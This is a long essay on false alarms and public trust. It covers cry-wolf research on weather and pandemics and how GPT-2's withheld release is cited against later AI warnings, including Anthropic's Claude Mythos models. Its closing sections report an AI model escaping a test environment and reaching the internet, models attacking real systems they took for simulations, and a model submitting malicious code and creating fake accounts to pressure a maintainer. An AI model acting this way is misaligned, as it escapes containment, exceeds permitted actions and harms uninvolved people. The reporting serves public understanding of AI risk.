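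Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug has a harmful dose, and that if it does, the harm is equally likely to begin at any of ten increasing doses. The first dose then has a 5% chance of doing harm. After five safe doses, the chance that a harmful dose exists falls to 33%, so the onlooker should trust the doctor less. But if there is a harmful dose, the harm must begin at one of the five remaining doses, so the sixth has a nearly 7% chance of doing harm (a fifth of 33%), and the onlooker should fear it more than the first.

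This argument works only if the harmful dose, if one exists, lies within the ten steps. Someone who keeps moving the range upward can make the same argument forever. Within those limits, GPT-2's uneventful release is a reason to trust the people who predicted harm from it a little less, but it gives little reason to think a far stronger model is safe.

### Why people would rather keep quiet

Few real listeners reason like this. In a modern version of the fable, the boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come out, see no wolf and decide that he exaggerates. When he gives the same warning the next day, some of them stay in bed. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats everyone. If the villagers' trust in the boy started at 50%, two days without a wolf should have lowered it only to 47%, so they should still have come out on the third day.

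The story is a little unfair to the villagers because it assumes 5% was a good estimate. They had no way of knowing why a boy who heard rustling in the bushes had settled on 5% and not 0.001%, because he didn't tell them.

People hesitate to warn of unlikely disasters because they expect blame if nothing happens, according to *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), which reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one study, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years and could recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Half were told that any warning would carry their names, and the rest that it would be anonymous. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous one.

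Another of the studies asked 500 AI researchers to imagine warning society about risks from advanced AI. They worried more about criticism for raising an unlikely but severe risk than for raising a likely but moderate one, although the two were described as equally important to prepare for. Participants in these studies only imagined giving warnings, and the difference in the virus study was moderate. But the fear of blame seems well founded. Caviola and colleagues found that people rated someone else's warning as less justified if the harm had not occurred, and so did a sample of judges and lawyers.

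Two other findings are relevant to OpenAI. People were much more willing to warn if others had already done so, because they would share any blame, and in February 2019 almost no other major laboratory had joined OpenAI in warning. Participants also trusted a warner more and blamed them less after a false alarm if the original warning had stated how likely the harm was, so giving a number seems to help with ordinary audiences as well as with the ideal listener. Researchers still debate whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings in practice, as *Socio-meteorology* (2021) notes in a study of flood warnings.

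### The case for a larger discount

One decent reason to punish false alarms more heavily than the arithmetic implies is that attention is limited. Villagers who turn out for every 5% chance of a wolf, flood or fire will not get the harvest in. They also don't have time to examine each warner's reasoning, so a crude rule, such as ignoring anyone who has been wrong twice, may serve them better than trying to calculate carefully.

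Low probability estimates also protect people who want attention. If a quiet outcome lowers trust by only one percentage point, an alarmist can always claim a 5% chance of danger, which is high enough to make people respond and too low for any single quiet night to refute. An audience that treats every warning as a yes or no removes this loophole. It will sometimes punish honest people, but it also gives them a reason to gather evidence before they speak.

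A warning's credibility also depends on the warner's interests. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they can't see. That person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but can sometimes benefit from exploiting the reputation. A laboratory that attracts press coverage, recruits or money by calling its own product dangerous gives listeners an obvious reason to be suspicious.

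If the villagers start with 20% trust in the boy instead of 50%, they should take his first 5% warning to mean a 1.1% chance of a wolf, and stop turning out after three quiet nights instead of thirty. This discount should come from their initial distrust, because one uneventful 5% warning lowers their trust only from 20% to 19%, about as small a drop as for any other warner. Critics who thought in February 2019 that OpenAI was after publicity had reason to doubt the warning then. The quiet months that followed added little to their case.

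A warner can reduce such doubts. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) uses game theory to model an authority that may order people out of a building on weak evidence, and people who decide whether to obey. In the model, the authority's orders become more credible if it gets better at detecting threats or loses more by giving an order. The paper treats better detection as the better option, because the extra loss is a waste.

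OpenAI's staff put up with months of ridicule over the warning, but it also brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had lost or gained overall. Evidence such as tests by outside researchers would have been more convincing.

These arguments justify asking anyone who issues a warning to provide evidence, give a numerical estimate and disclose their interests. OpenAI did poorly on the first two. The arguments also justify ignoring someone who does none of these things and whose many past warnings came to nothing. They don't justify calling someone an alarmist over one hedged warning that came to nothing, such as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

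### Whose credit is spent

So far the example has had a single warner. But seven people signed the GPT-2 announcement on behalf of a laboratory, and listeners have since held the false alarm against a much larger group.

A charge of bad judgment should follow the person. Three of the signatories, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and whatever GPT-2 revealed about their judgment still applies to them there. A charge about incentives and procedures, such as the decision to brief journalists before researchers, should stay with OpenAI for as long as it still works that way. Anyone who discounts an OpenAI warning in 2026 because of GPT-2 has to assume that much the same people, methods or incentives are behind it.

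The broadest version of the accusation blames everyone who worries about AI, including people who said nothing in 2019 and people who disagreed with OpenAI. Buck, who talked Connor Leahy out of publishing his copy of the model, had correctly expected GPT-2 to do little direct harm. Anyone who treats GPT-2 as a failure of "the people who worry about AI" still counts it against him.

After one warner's false alarm, a listener can reasonably trust another warner less, but only to the extent that the two rely on the same reasoning. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that they do, so that both are reliable or neither is, and that otherwise their reliability is independent. If the first warner gave the predicted harm a 90% chance and it didn't happen, trust in the second should fall from 50% to about 42%. If the first had given it a 5% chance, trust in the second should fall by about a quarter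 of a percentage point. Someone who repeated OpenAI's argument about GPT-2 should therefore lose more trust, while someone who worries about AI for unrelated reasons, such as the difficulty of controlling very capable systems, should lose almost none.

Distrusting the whole group after one member's false alarm also gives its members bad incentives. People have less reason to be careful when everyone shares the loss of trust from their false alarms, and they gain little by keeping quiet when others don't. Caviola and colleagues describe the opposite pressure, in which people say too little because each fears being blamed. Both pressures can operate at once, with attention-seekers warning too often and cautious experts too rarely. Listeners can reduce the first by checking who gave a warning before deciding whom to stop believing.

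Under that check, headline writers would bear part of the blame for the GPT-2 episode, but OpenAI would still be responsible for its vague warning and its handling of journalists.

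## What studies of false alarms show about later trust

Since at least the 1980s, psychologists and disaster researchers have tested whether people stop responding to alarms that keep turning out false. In laboratory experiments, people often do stop. Results from field research, mostly on tornadoes and hurricanes, are mixed, and many people who have experienced several false alarms still respond to the next warning.

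### Alarms in the laboratory

In *Cry Wolf*, Breznitz (1984) ran a series of experiments on people who were expecting an electric shock. In one version, volunteers received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began, so in his next experiment Breznitz used instructions to change how long people had to decide. He wanted to separate a false alarm's effect on people's fear of the next warning from its effect on whether they protect themselves. The distinction matters because someone can be less frightened the second time and still take cover.

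In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students left some alarms unanswered. In later work, Bliss found that people respond to alarms roughly in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. This can be a bad policy when ignoring a genuine alarm is far worse than responding to a false one.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes a University of Washington experiment that more closely resembled a public warning. Students took the role of managing a town's winter roads for 60 nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and chose whether to spend $1,000 of play money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. Salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

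Most of the students also got advice from a computer program. For some, the program recommended salting at that 20% threshold, and for others at 10%, 30% or 40%, so some groups saw far more false alarms than others. After LeClerc excluded people who didn't seem to take the task seriously or who salted every night, 354 students remained. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Chance of freezing at which the program advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Mean trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
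|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

The compliance score compares how often students followed the advice with how often students who got no advice made the same choice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

Cutting false alarms from 38 to 8 raised trust by only 0.43 points on a six-point scale. Compliance also rose at first, but it collapsed at the 40% threshold, probably because the program had failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes. Waiting for stronger evidence before warning reduces false alarms but misses more real events, and in this experiment the missed events eventually lowered compliance more than the reduction in false alarms had raised it.

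LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) reported the experiment in a journal article, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. They called the effect significant but moderate and said it was the first evidence they knew of from a controlled experiment on weather decisions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

### Tornadoes and hurricanes

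About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. After allowing for differences such as the strength of the tornado and how early the warning came, Simmons and Sutter estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

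This is the most worrying result in the field, and it rests on death counts, which don't depend on what people remember or say about themselves. But Simmons and Sutter compared places and inferred that people had ignored warnings, without observing anyone do so. That inference could be wrong if areas with many false alarms also differ in some way that their statistics did not capture.

A study of hurricane evacuations had a different result. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered nearly identical coastal evacuations for two storms, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter and their assistants interviewed 323 people outside grocery and discount stores, 271 of them in South Carolina. Dow told an online meeting of emergency managers that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran (Dow 1998, *Repeat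 Response to Hurricane Evacuation Warnings*).

More people left for Fran than for Bertha, which is the opposite of what we would expect if false alarms put people off. But Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha hadn't been a false alarm. The reasons people gave are better evidence. When the interviewers asked about the next hurricane, 21% said they would stay. Only a few of them mentioned false alarms, while many thought their home was safe, and 81% had stayed for both earlier storms. Another 48% said it would depend, mostly on the storm's strength and path. Fewer than 2% of that group said it would depend on an official order.

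Despite that last figure, Dow thought officials had lost credibility. South Carolina's residents were still evacuating, but they were deciding for themselves, largely from television. Between 15% and 18% named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6% to 8% for the governor's office. The interviews can't show that false alarms caused the loss, because nobody had asked the same people before Bertha, and cable television and the internet were giving them other sources of information anyway.

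In the largest of these studies, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people across twelve southeastern states through four online questionnaires in July and August 2016. They matched each person's postal code with five years of local tornado warnings. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had taken shelter or gathered supplies after a warning. Each extra percentage point in the perceived false-alarm ratio was associated with about 0.8% higher odds of having acted. Neither the actual ratio in their county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had acted.

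People who thought the warnings were accurate were also more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by 1.4% to 1.7% per point. It is odd that both beliefs were linked to taking action. One possible explanation is that people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms, think better of the forecasts and take shelter more often, in which case they aren't taking shelter because of the false alarms. Lim and colleagues called the result puzzling and asked for more research.

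They still advised forecasters who were undecided about a tornado warning to issue it. The advice may be right, but their data support it only weakly. In the average participant's county, 87% or 88% of warnings had been false, and for about 30% of participants, all of them had been. So few participants lived under reliable warnings that the survey had little chance of showing how such people behave.

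After eight false alarms from a siren in Carnation, Washington, a resident told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that if it sounded that day, she would wait and try to find out whether the danger was real. She added that waiting was probably the wrong decision. One town's experience can't settle what the surveys leave open, but it shows that the effect found in the laboratory does occur outside it.

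### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers summarise each other's work. Lim and colleagues list the road-salting experiment among studies that found no false-alarm effect, although LeClerc and Joslyn reported one. Both descriptions have some basis. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust or compliance, but the comparison across all four thresholds did show an effect. The groups in the narrower comparison had fewer than 40 students each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

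A larger problem is that people don't know how often their warnings are false. The southeastern residents guessed 39%, less than half the true figure, and their guesses had almost no correlation with their own county's record (0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). An earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues, of 804 people in counties that had recently had tornado warnings, found the same mismatch. But in that survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they did not report seeing more of them. Perhaps people pick up habits from neighbours without keeping count, or something else about those counties explains both the false alarms and the lower rate of sheltering. In a study of Nebraska undergraduates, by contrast, a higher perceived ratio was associated with less sheltering. The studies therefore disagree about whether the actual or the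 perceived ratio matters, as well as about its effect.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado appears in the stated place and time. When Trainor's team surveyed the public, some people counted any forecast that was wrong in any respect, and others thought a false alarm was a siren going off by accident. Some treated a tornado that changed direction as a near miss. PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who run warning systems, notes that the public can easily confuse the two.

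The distinction could explain much of the difference between hurricanes and sirens. Bertha and Fran hit the next state, and their winds damaged property in South Carolina. Anyone watching television could see that the governor had been worried about a real danger. A siren that sounds because of a fault gives people no such evidence, so residents can reasonably conclude that the equipment is unreliable and discount the next alarm.

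Finally, people's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behaviour. After a false alarm, 58% of the southeastern participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of them and 55% said they would look for more information before deciding. These answers are compatible, but a person looking for more information during a tornado may lose the minutes that the warning was supposed to provide. Participants also reported their past behaviour long afterwards, and may have remembered themselves as more careful than they were.

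Frequent false alarms probably make people less likely to respond to later warnings, especially when a long run of them comes from one device or programme and people can't find a reason for them. This research gives little evidence that a single false alarm destroys trust in whoever issued it. However, most of the studies concern warnings too routine to be remembered individually, so the findings may not apply to the rare, expensive and memorable warnings that governments also issue.

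### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill with influenza, and in early February one died after leaving his sickbed for a march. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that he and several others had a swine flu virus. Richard Krause, who had just become director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, recalled in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that scientists believed it descended directly from the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. They had found antibodies to this type of virus in survivors of that pandemic and thought it had since persisted in pigs.

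The comparison with the 1918 pandemic was alarming, because *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts the number of extra American deaths in that pandemic at 546,000. In February 1976, the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne also wrote in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years (Sencer and Millar, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, 2006). The last two had been in 1957 and 1968.

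Other evidence was more reassuring. Blood tests showed that about 200 men at the base had caught the virus, and apart from one or two deaths the illness was reportedly mild. Nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. But an influenza virus that appears in late winter can return in the autumn, and a vaccine takes months to make, so officials could not wait to see whether this one would.

In March, David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country. A government adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but the CDC's leaders rejected the idea because they thought influenza would spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced the campaign and asked Congress for $135 million. He called an epidemic a very real possibility but didn't give a probability.

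Before the campaign started, insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, and Congress had to pass a law in August making the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits. By then the southern hemisphere's winter was nearly over and the virus had not appeared there either. The government had set no date or condition for reconsidering, and vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections. Investigators did not find that the vaccine was responsible, but several states paused their clinics.

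Doctors then began reporting Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. The government suspended the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. Researchers later estimated the risk at roughly one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations. That risk would have been well worth taking in a pandemic like that of 1918, but the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Sencer lost his job early the next year.

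The new health secretary asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to review the affair, and they criticised officials for treating several decisions as one. The government could have ordered the vaccine in March and waited until the summer, when it would have had more evidence, to decide whether to vaccinate people. One can accept this criticism and still think the alarm was reasonable.

The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign may have done lasting damage to American trust in vaccines and health officials, as people often say, but that is much harder to document than the events themselves. Measuring the damage would require comparable surveys from before and after the campaign, and a way to separate its effect from those of Vietnam and Watergate, which had already damaged trust in government. It would also require separating the effect of the false alarm from that of the injuries. Someone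 who refuses the next vaccine because the last one paralysed a neighbour is reacting to harm from the precaution, and would have the same reason to refuse if the pandemic had come.

The 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did spread around the world but was much milder than expected, left better records of trust. *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* surveyed the same 602 people in Switzerland in the spring of 2009 and again a year later, and found that their trust had fallen in almost every institution in the survey. The study had no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic, so its results don't show how much of the fall was due to the pandemic turning out milder than expected.

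In France and Finland, too, the effect of the false alarm is hard to separate from other causes of distrust. Only 8% of the French population was vaccinated against H1N1 flu in 2009. *Vaccine hesitancy among general practitioners in Southern France* links the low uptake to public controversy over alarmist official statements, as well as the campaign's cost, secretive purchasing, advisers' conflicts of interest and the vaccine's safety. In Finland, *Why do parents refuse childhood vaccination?* found that many parents who refused vaccines traced their distrust partly to 2009, citing both the pandemic and the side effects of that year's vaccine. These cases suggest that a false alarm damages trust most when the precaution also hurts people or when someone seems to have profited from it.

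### What helps people keep believing warnings

The best-tested remedy is to state how likely the danger is. In the road-salting experiment, some students saw the probability of freezing along with the program's advice, while others saw only the advice. Trust averaged 2.74 in the first group and 2.49 in the second, and the compliance scores were 1.12 and 1.06. The gain in trust is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which statisticians usually call small.

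The students also made better decisions when they saw the probability. At the 20% threshold, the choices of those who saw only the advice had an average expected cost of $1,050 a night, and adding the probability reduced this to $991. Perfect decisions would have cost $920, so the probability closed nearly half the gap. Making the program less likely to raise the alarm did not significantly improve decisions. LeClerc concluded that forecasters would do better to publish the uncertainty than to suppress warnings.

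Probabilities probably help because a student who sees a 25% chance of freezing, salts the road and wakes up to a mild morning has no reason to think the program was wrong. Someone who sees only an instruction to salt may well feel misled. An ideal listener in the belief-updating example would reason in a similar way, and the results for the imagined warnings that Caviola and colleagues tested point the same way.

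There is limited evidence that explaining a false alarm afterwards restores trust. Breznitz devoted a chapter to attempts to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. PrepareCenter recommends that authorities explain why false alarms and near misses occur, and say what they do and do not know about a threat. This advice is sensible, and an explanation could at least help people distinguish a storm that turned away from a siren that malfunctioned. But the advice doesn't measure how much trust an explanation wins back, which may depend on whether people believe the person explaining.

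The hurricane interviews also suggest that people need less trust in an official when they can check the evidence themselves. South Carolina residents could compare the governor's evacuation order with storm tracks on television, and many continued to evacuate even though they did not consider the governor's office especially reliable.

### From weather to warnings about AI

All of these findings come from natural hazards, disease and equipment alarms, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork. A weather service issues many warnings of the same kind, and everyone knows within hours whether the storm arrived. A company that warns about a new AI model may do so once, about a harm with no fixed date, and a later model may be so different that the outcome of the first warning is weak evidence about it. Nobody can yet calculate a meaningful false-alarm ratio for such warnings.

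The tornado surveys give some reason to doubt that people will be more forgiving of AI warnings because the record is so short. If people who live with dozens of tornado warnings form impressions of their accuracy that are unrelated to the record, people thinking about AI will probably rely on impressions too, and a single memorable story could shape them. GPT-2 was easier to remember than an ordinary tornado warning because it had a name and a slogan.

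The closest parallel may be Iben Browning's prediction of a major earthquake on the New Madrid Fault, in the central United States, around 3 December 1990. Browning was a consultant, not a seismologist. The news media covered his prediction heavily, but no major earthquake occurred. Major and Atwood, in *Changes in media credibility when a predicted disaster doesn't happen*, found that some people rated the reports as less believable afterwards but others rated them as more believable.

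Eight years later, the Southeast Missourian's *Quake, rattle and roll* (1998) reported a study by the sociologist John Farley, who found that the region's residents were not very worried about a large earthquake, though the fault was as dangerous as before. Browning's failed prediction might explain their lack of worry, but so might eight years without a serious earthquake. The effect of a warning about AI is similarly hard to isolate, because public concern about AI also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to any one warning.

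Unlike the weather service, AI companies also face suspicion about their motives. The Swiss study distinguishes trust in an institution's competence from trust in its motives. A forecaster who gets a tornado wrong loses some trust in their competence, but hardly anyone thinks forecasters gain from frightening people. OpenAI's critics doubted its motives from the first day, so a better forecasting record would not have answered them. Early tests by outsiders might have, much as televised storm tracks did for coastal residents in 1996.

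Publishing a probability would be easy for an AI developer, but it may work less well than it did for the students. The students received probabilities from real weather forecasts with a sound statistical basis, and over 60 nights they could see that a 25% chance of freezing usually meant no ice. An AI developer who announces a 5% chance of serious misuse can't offer a comparable run of results, so listeners have to take the number largely on trust. A developer could start to build such a record by publishing smaller forecasts, with probabilities and dates, that outsiders can check within months.

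## How GPT-2 is used against later AI warnings

By the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, programmers were learning as history that OpenAI had deemed GPT-2 too dangerous to release. *GPT-2* (Shibuya, 2022), a technical introduction to the model, repeated the claim and then quoted OpenAI's announcement, which did not make it. Over the next four years, AI companies and researchers gave much graver warnings about far more capable systems, and people who doubted those warnings kept citing GPT-2.

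### Looking for the failed predictions

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose chaired a panel of technologists and AI experts at the DealBook Summit, a business conference. He told them that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

Roose was describing how listeners react, which doesn't settle whether the advocates had earned that reaction. That same month, one advocate tried to find out by asking on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. The search was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them probably shared the advocate's views. Nobody offered such a prediction. People replied with proposals to regulate models that later looked harmless, some claims by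 a small protest group, and GPT-2.

In January 2025, the advocate answered that OpenAI had delayed GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and other low-level misuse. OpenAI's list of four misuses confirms this. Critics can fairly fault OpenAI for a false alarm about spam and fake news, but anyone who cites GPT-2 against a warning of human extinction is citing a forecast that OpenAI never made.

Some of the other examples are similarly flawed, because critics often treat a call for regulation as a prediction. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that machines smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong before 2043. The advocate accepted that long time horizons can't protect a movement from criticism forever, and said it would be fair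 to say that safety advocates cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appears within ten years.

Some people distrusted the warnings for reasons unrelated to the track record of earlier ones. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, blamed hostility to AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Someone who thinks the warnings are paid for would hardly trust the people giving them more if GPT-2 had turned out to be as harmful as OpenAI feared.

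### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main reason was its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which could help defenders repair programs but also help attackers break into them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they use it only for cybersecurity. The Decoder lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, plus more than 40 other organisations with access. By June the total was about 150, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*.

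Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's previous best model had almost never turned a flaw into a working attack on its own, but Mythos Preview often did.

The warning was narrower than many of the reactions to it. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and said in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview. It also called the model the best-behaved it had trained, but warned that its rare misbehavior could be serious because a more capable model can do more damage. An early version had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it escaped. Before letting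 its own staff use the model widely in February, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that it would not damage the company's systems, the first time it had done such a check.

Anthropic, like OpenAI in 2019, withheld a model mainly because of what people might do with it. Many readers saw the resemblance at once. Within a day of the announcement, the user surprisetalk had reposted Slate's old article about GPT-2 on Hacker News. Although the new warning came from Anthropic, a commenter there joked about OpenAI, asking for a compilation of "classic OpenAI moments". The suggested entries included GPT-2, an early image generator that OpenAI had also treated as risky, and rumours of secret breakthroughs. The same commenter loved using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so evidently a person can rely on these products every day and still find the warnings about them tiresome.

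Sacks, too, invoked the boy who cried wolf. The technology writer Om Malik made a different complaint in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), arguing that the model's name discouraged checking. He wrote that the ancient Greeks distinguished *logos*, a claim people could question, from *mythos*, a story they received. A name is poor evidence of how a company wants people to treat its claims, particularly when the company had just published a 244-page report on the model. But Malik's complaint has some force, because readers of the report could not try the model themselves.

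People who work in software security had better grounds for an opinion. Simon Willison, a developer quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain Linux, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been mostly rubbish until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports.

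Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg were describing AI tools in general, so their accounts support Anthropic's view of where the technology was heading but are weak evidence about Mythos Preview. They also give reason to doubt how much withholding the model could achieve. Willison wanted OpenAI to join the effort because its GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. If competitors were close behind, Anthropic was gaining time, as OpenAI had been in 2019, and the value of that time depended on how much software the partners could repair before others caught up.

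Outsiders could also check some of the claims more easily than others. A program's maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw is real, but they can't confirm a total of thousands while most of the flaws remain secret, and secrecy is the responsible choice until someone repairs them. The reported flaws don't establish how much an ordinary criminal would have gained from access to the model, which was the most important question for the decision.

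### The two announcements compared

| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm feared | Fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing | Attacks on software |
| Evidence published | Test scores, hand-picked samples and a generator of fake reviews | Particular flaws in well-known programs, comparisons with the previous model, a long system card |
| Outside checks | Reporters saw the model first, and research partners came in May | Outside groups, including government organisations, tested it before the announcement |
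| Revenue forgone | Little, since OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory | General sales for nine weeks |
| Conditions for release | None, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months | Safeguards, to be refined first on a less risky model |
| Meaning of "release" | Anyone could download the weights and keep them | Customers could use the model on Anthropic's terms |

Anthropic offered better evidence than OpenAI had. OpenAI had shown that GPT-2 could write a convincing paragraph and left readers to imagine how someone might misuse it, while Anthropic could point to a flaw in a named program that then needed fixing. Anthropic also did better on outside checks, which would have helped OpenAI most in 2019. But Anthropic chose the testers, made the decision itself, and did not publish everything the testers found, so the public still had to take a good deal on trust.

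The revenue Anthropic gave up is harder to judge. It had a product that businesses would have paid for immediately. It offered its partners up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, according to The Decoder. After the free use ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. So Anthropic gave up some sales but not all, and it never published an estimate of the loss. It also received a great deal of attention, which may have been worth more than the lost sales. Because the size of both the loss and the benefit is unknown, the lost revenue is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

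Anthropic at least described what had to happen before a wide release. It would build safeguards for an upcoming model in its less powerful Opus series, improve them there, and only then make Mythos-class models widely available. OpenAI's February post contained no such sequence. But as The Decoder describes Anthropic's plan, it included no date and no test that the safeguards would have to pass, so Anthropic kept nearly as much discretion over the timing as OpenAI had.

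The last row of the table weakens the analogy. OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights, whereas Anthropic was deciding whether to sell access that it could later restrict. But an attacker needs only a short time with a capable model to find a flaw, and withdrawing access afterwards would not undo the attack.

### "Scare, hype, release"

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Fable 5, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. When a user asks Fable 5 about certain risky subjects, a weaker model answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and at first only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers could use it. Both cost $10 per million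 input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argued that the release exposed the earlier warnings as a tactic. He reminded readers that he had told them in April not to panic. Since then, he wrote, the world had not ended, Anthropic's valuation had leapt, and a model supposedly too dangerous to release had become available to anyone who could pay. He noted that three of Anthropic's founders had signed the GPT-2 announcement. In his view, they had been repeating the same pattern of "scare, hype, release" for seven years.

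Marcus is right that the same people were involved and to be suspicious of the timing. Anthropic wrote that it had designed the safeguards to let it release the model "both safely and quickly", and speed mattered to its business. But a company that honestly thinks a model needs safeguards will also warn about it, attract coverage and eventually release it, so the pattern Marcus describes doesn't show whether a company is cynical or careful. To tell, one would have to look at what changed between the warning and the release.

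In 2019 OpenAI published the same GPT-2 weights it had withheld, after nine months of monitoring and testing led it to conclude that the added risk was small. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic released a model with safeguards and kept the less restricted version for selected users, much as it had planned in April. Critics could reasonably ask whether nine weeks were enough to make the safeguards reliable, but it would be unfair to say that Anthropic had simply dropped its objection.

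If nothing terrible happened between April and June, that is also weak evidence for either side. Only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview then, so Anthropic and Marcus would both have expected that result. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were properly tested once it published the full model. Fears about Fable 5 can't be tested as cleanly, because people can use it only with the safeguards in place.

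### What happened from July onwards

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended practice network. The institute later reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The conditions favored the attacker because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that Anthropic had invented the danger in April.

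Some models also broke into real systems. Anthropic described four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The UK institute examined a case of its own in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

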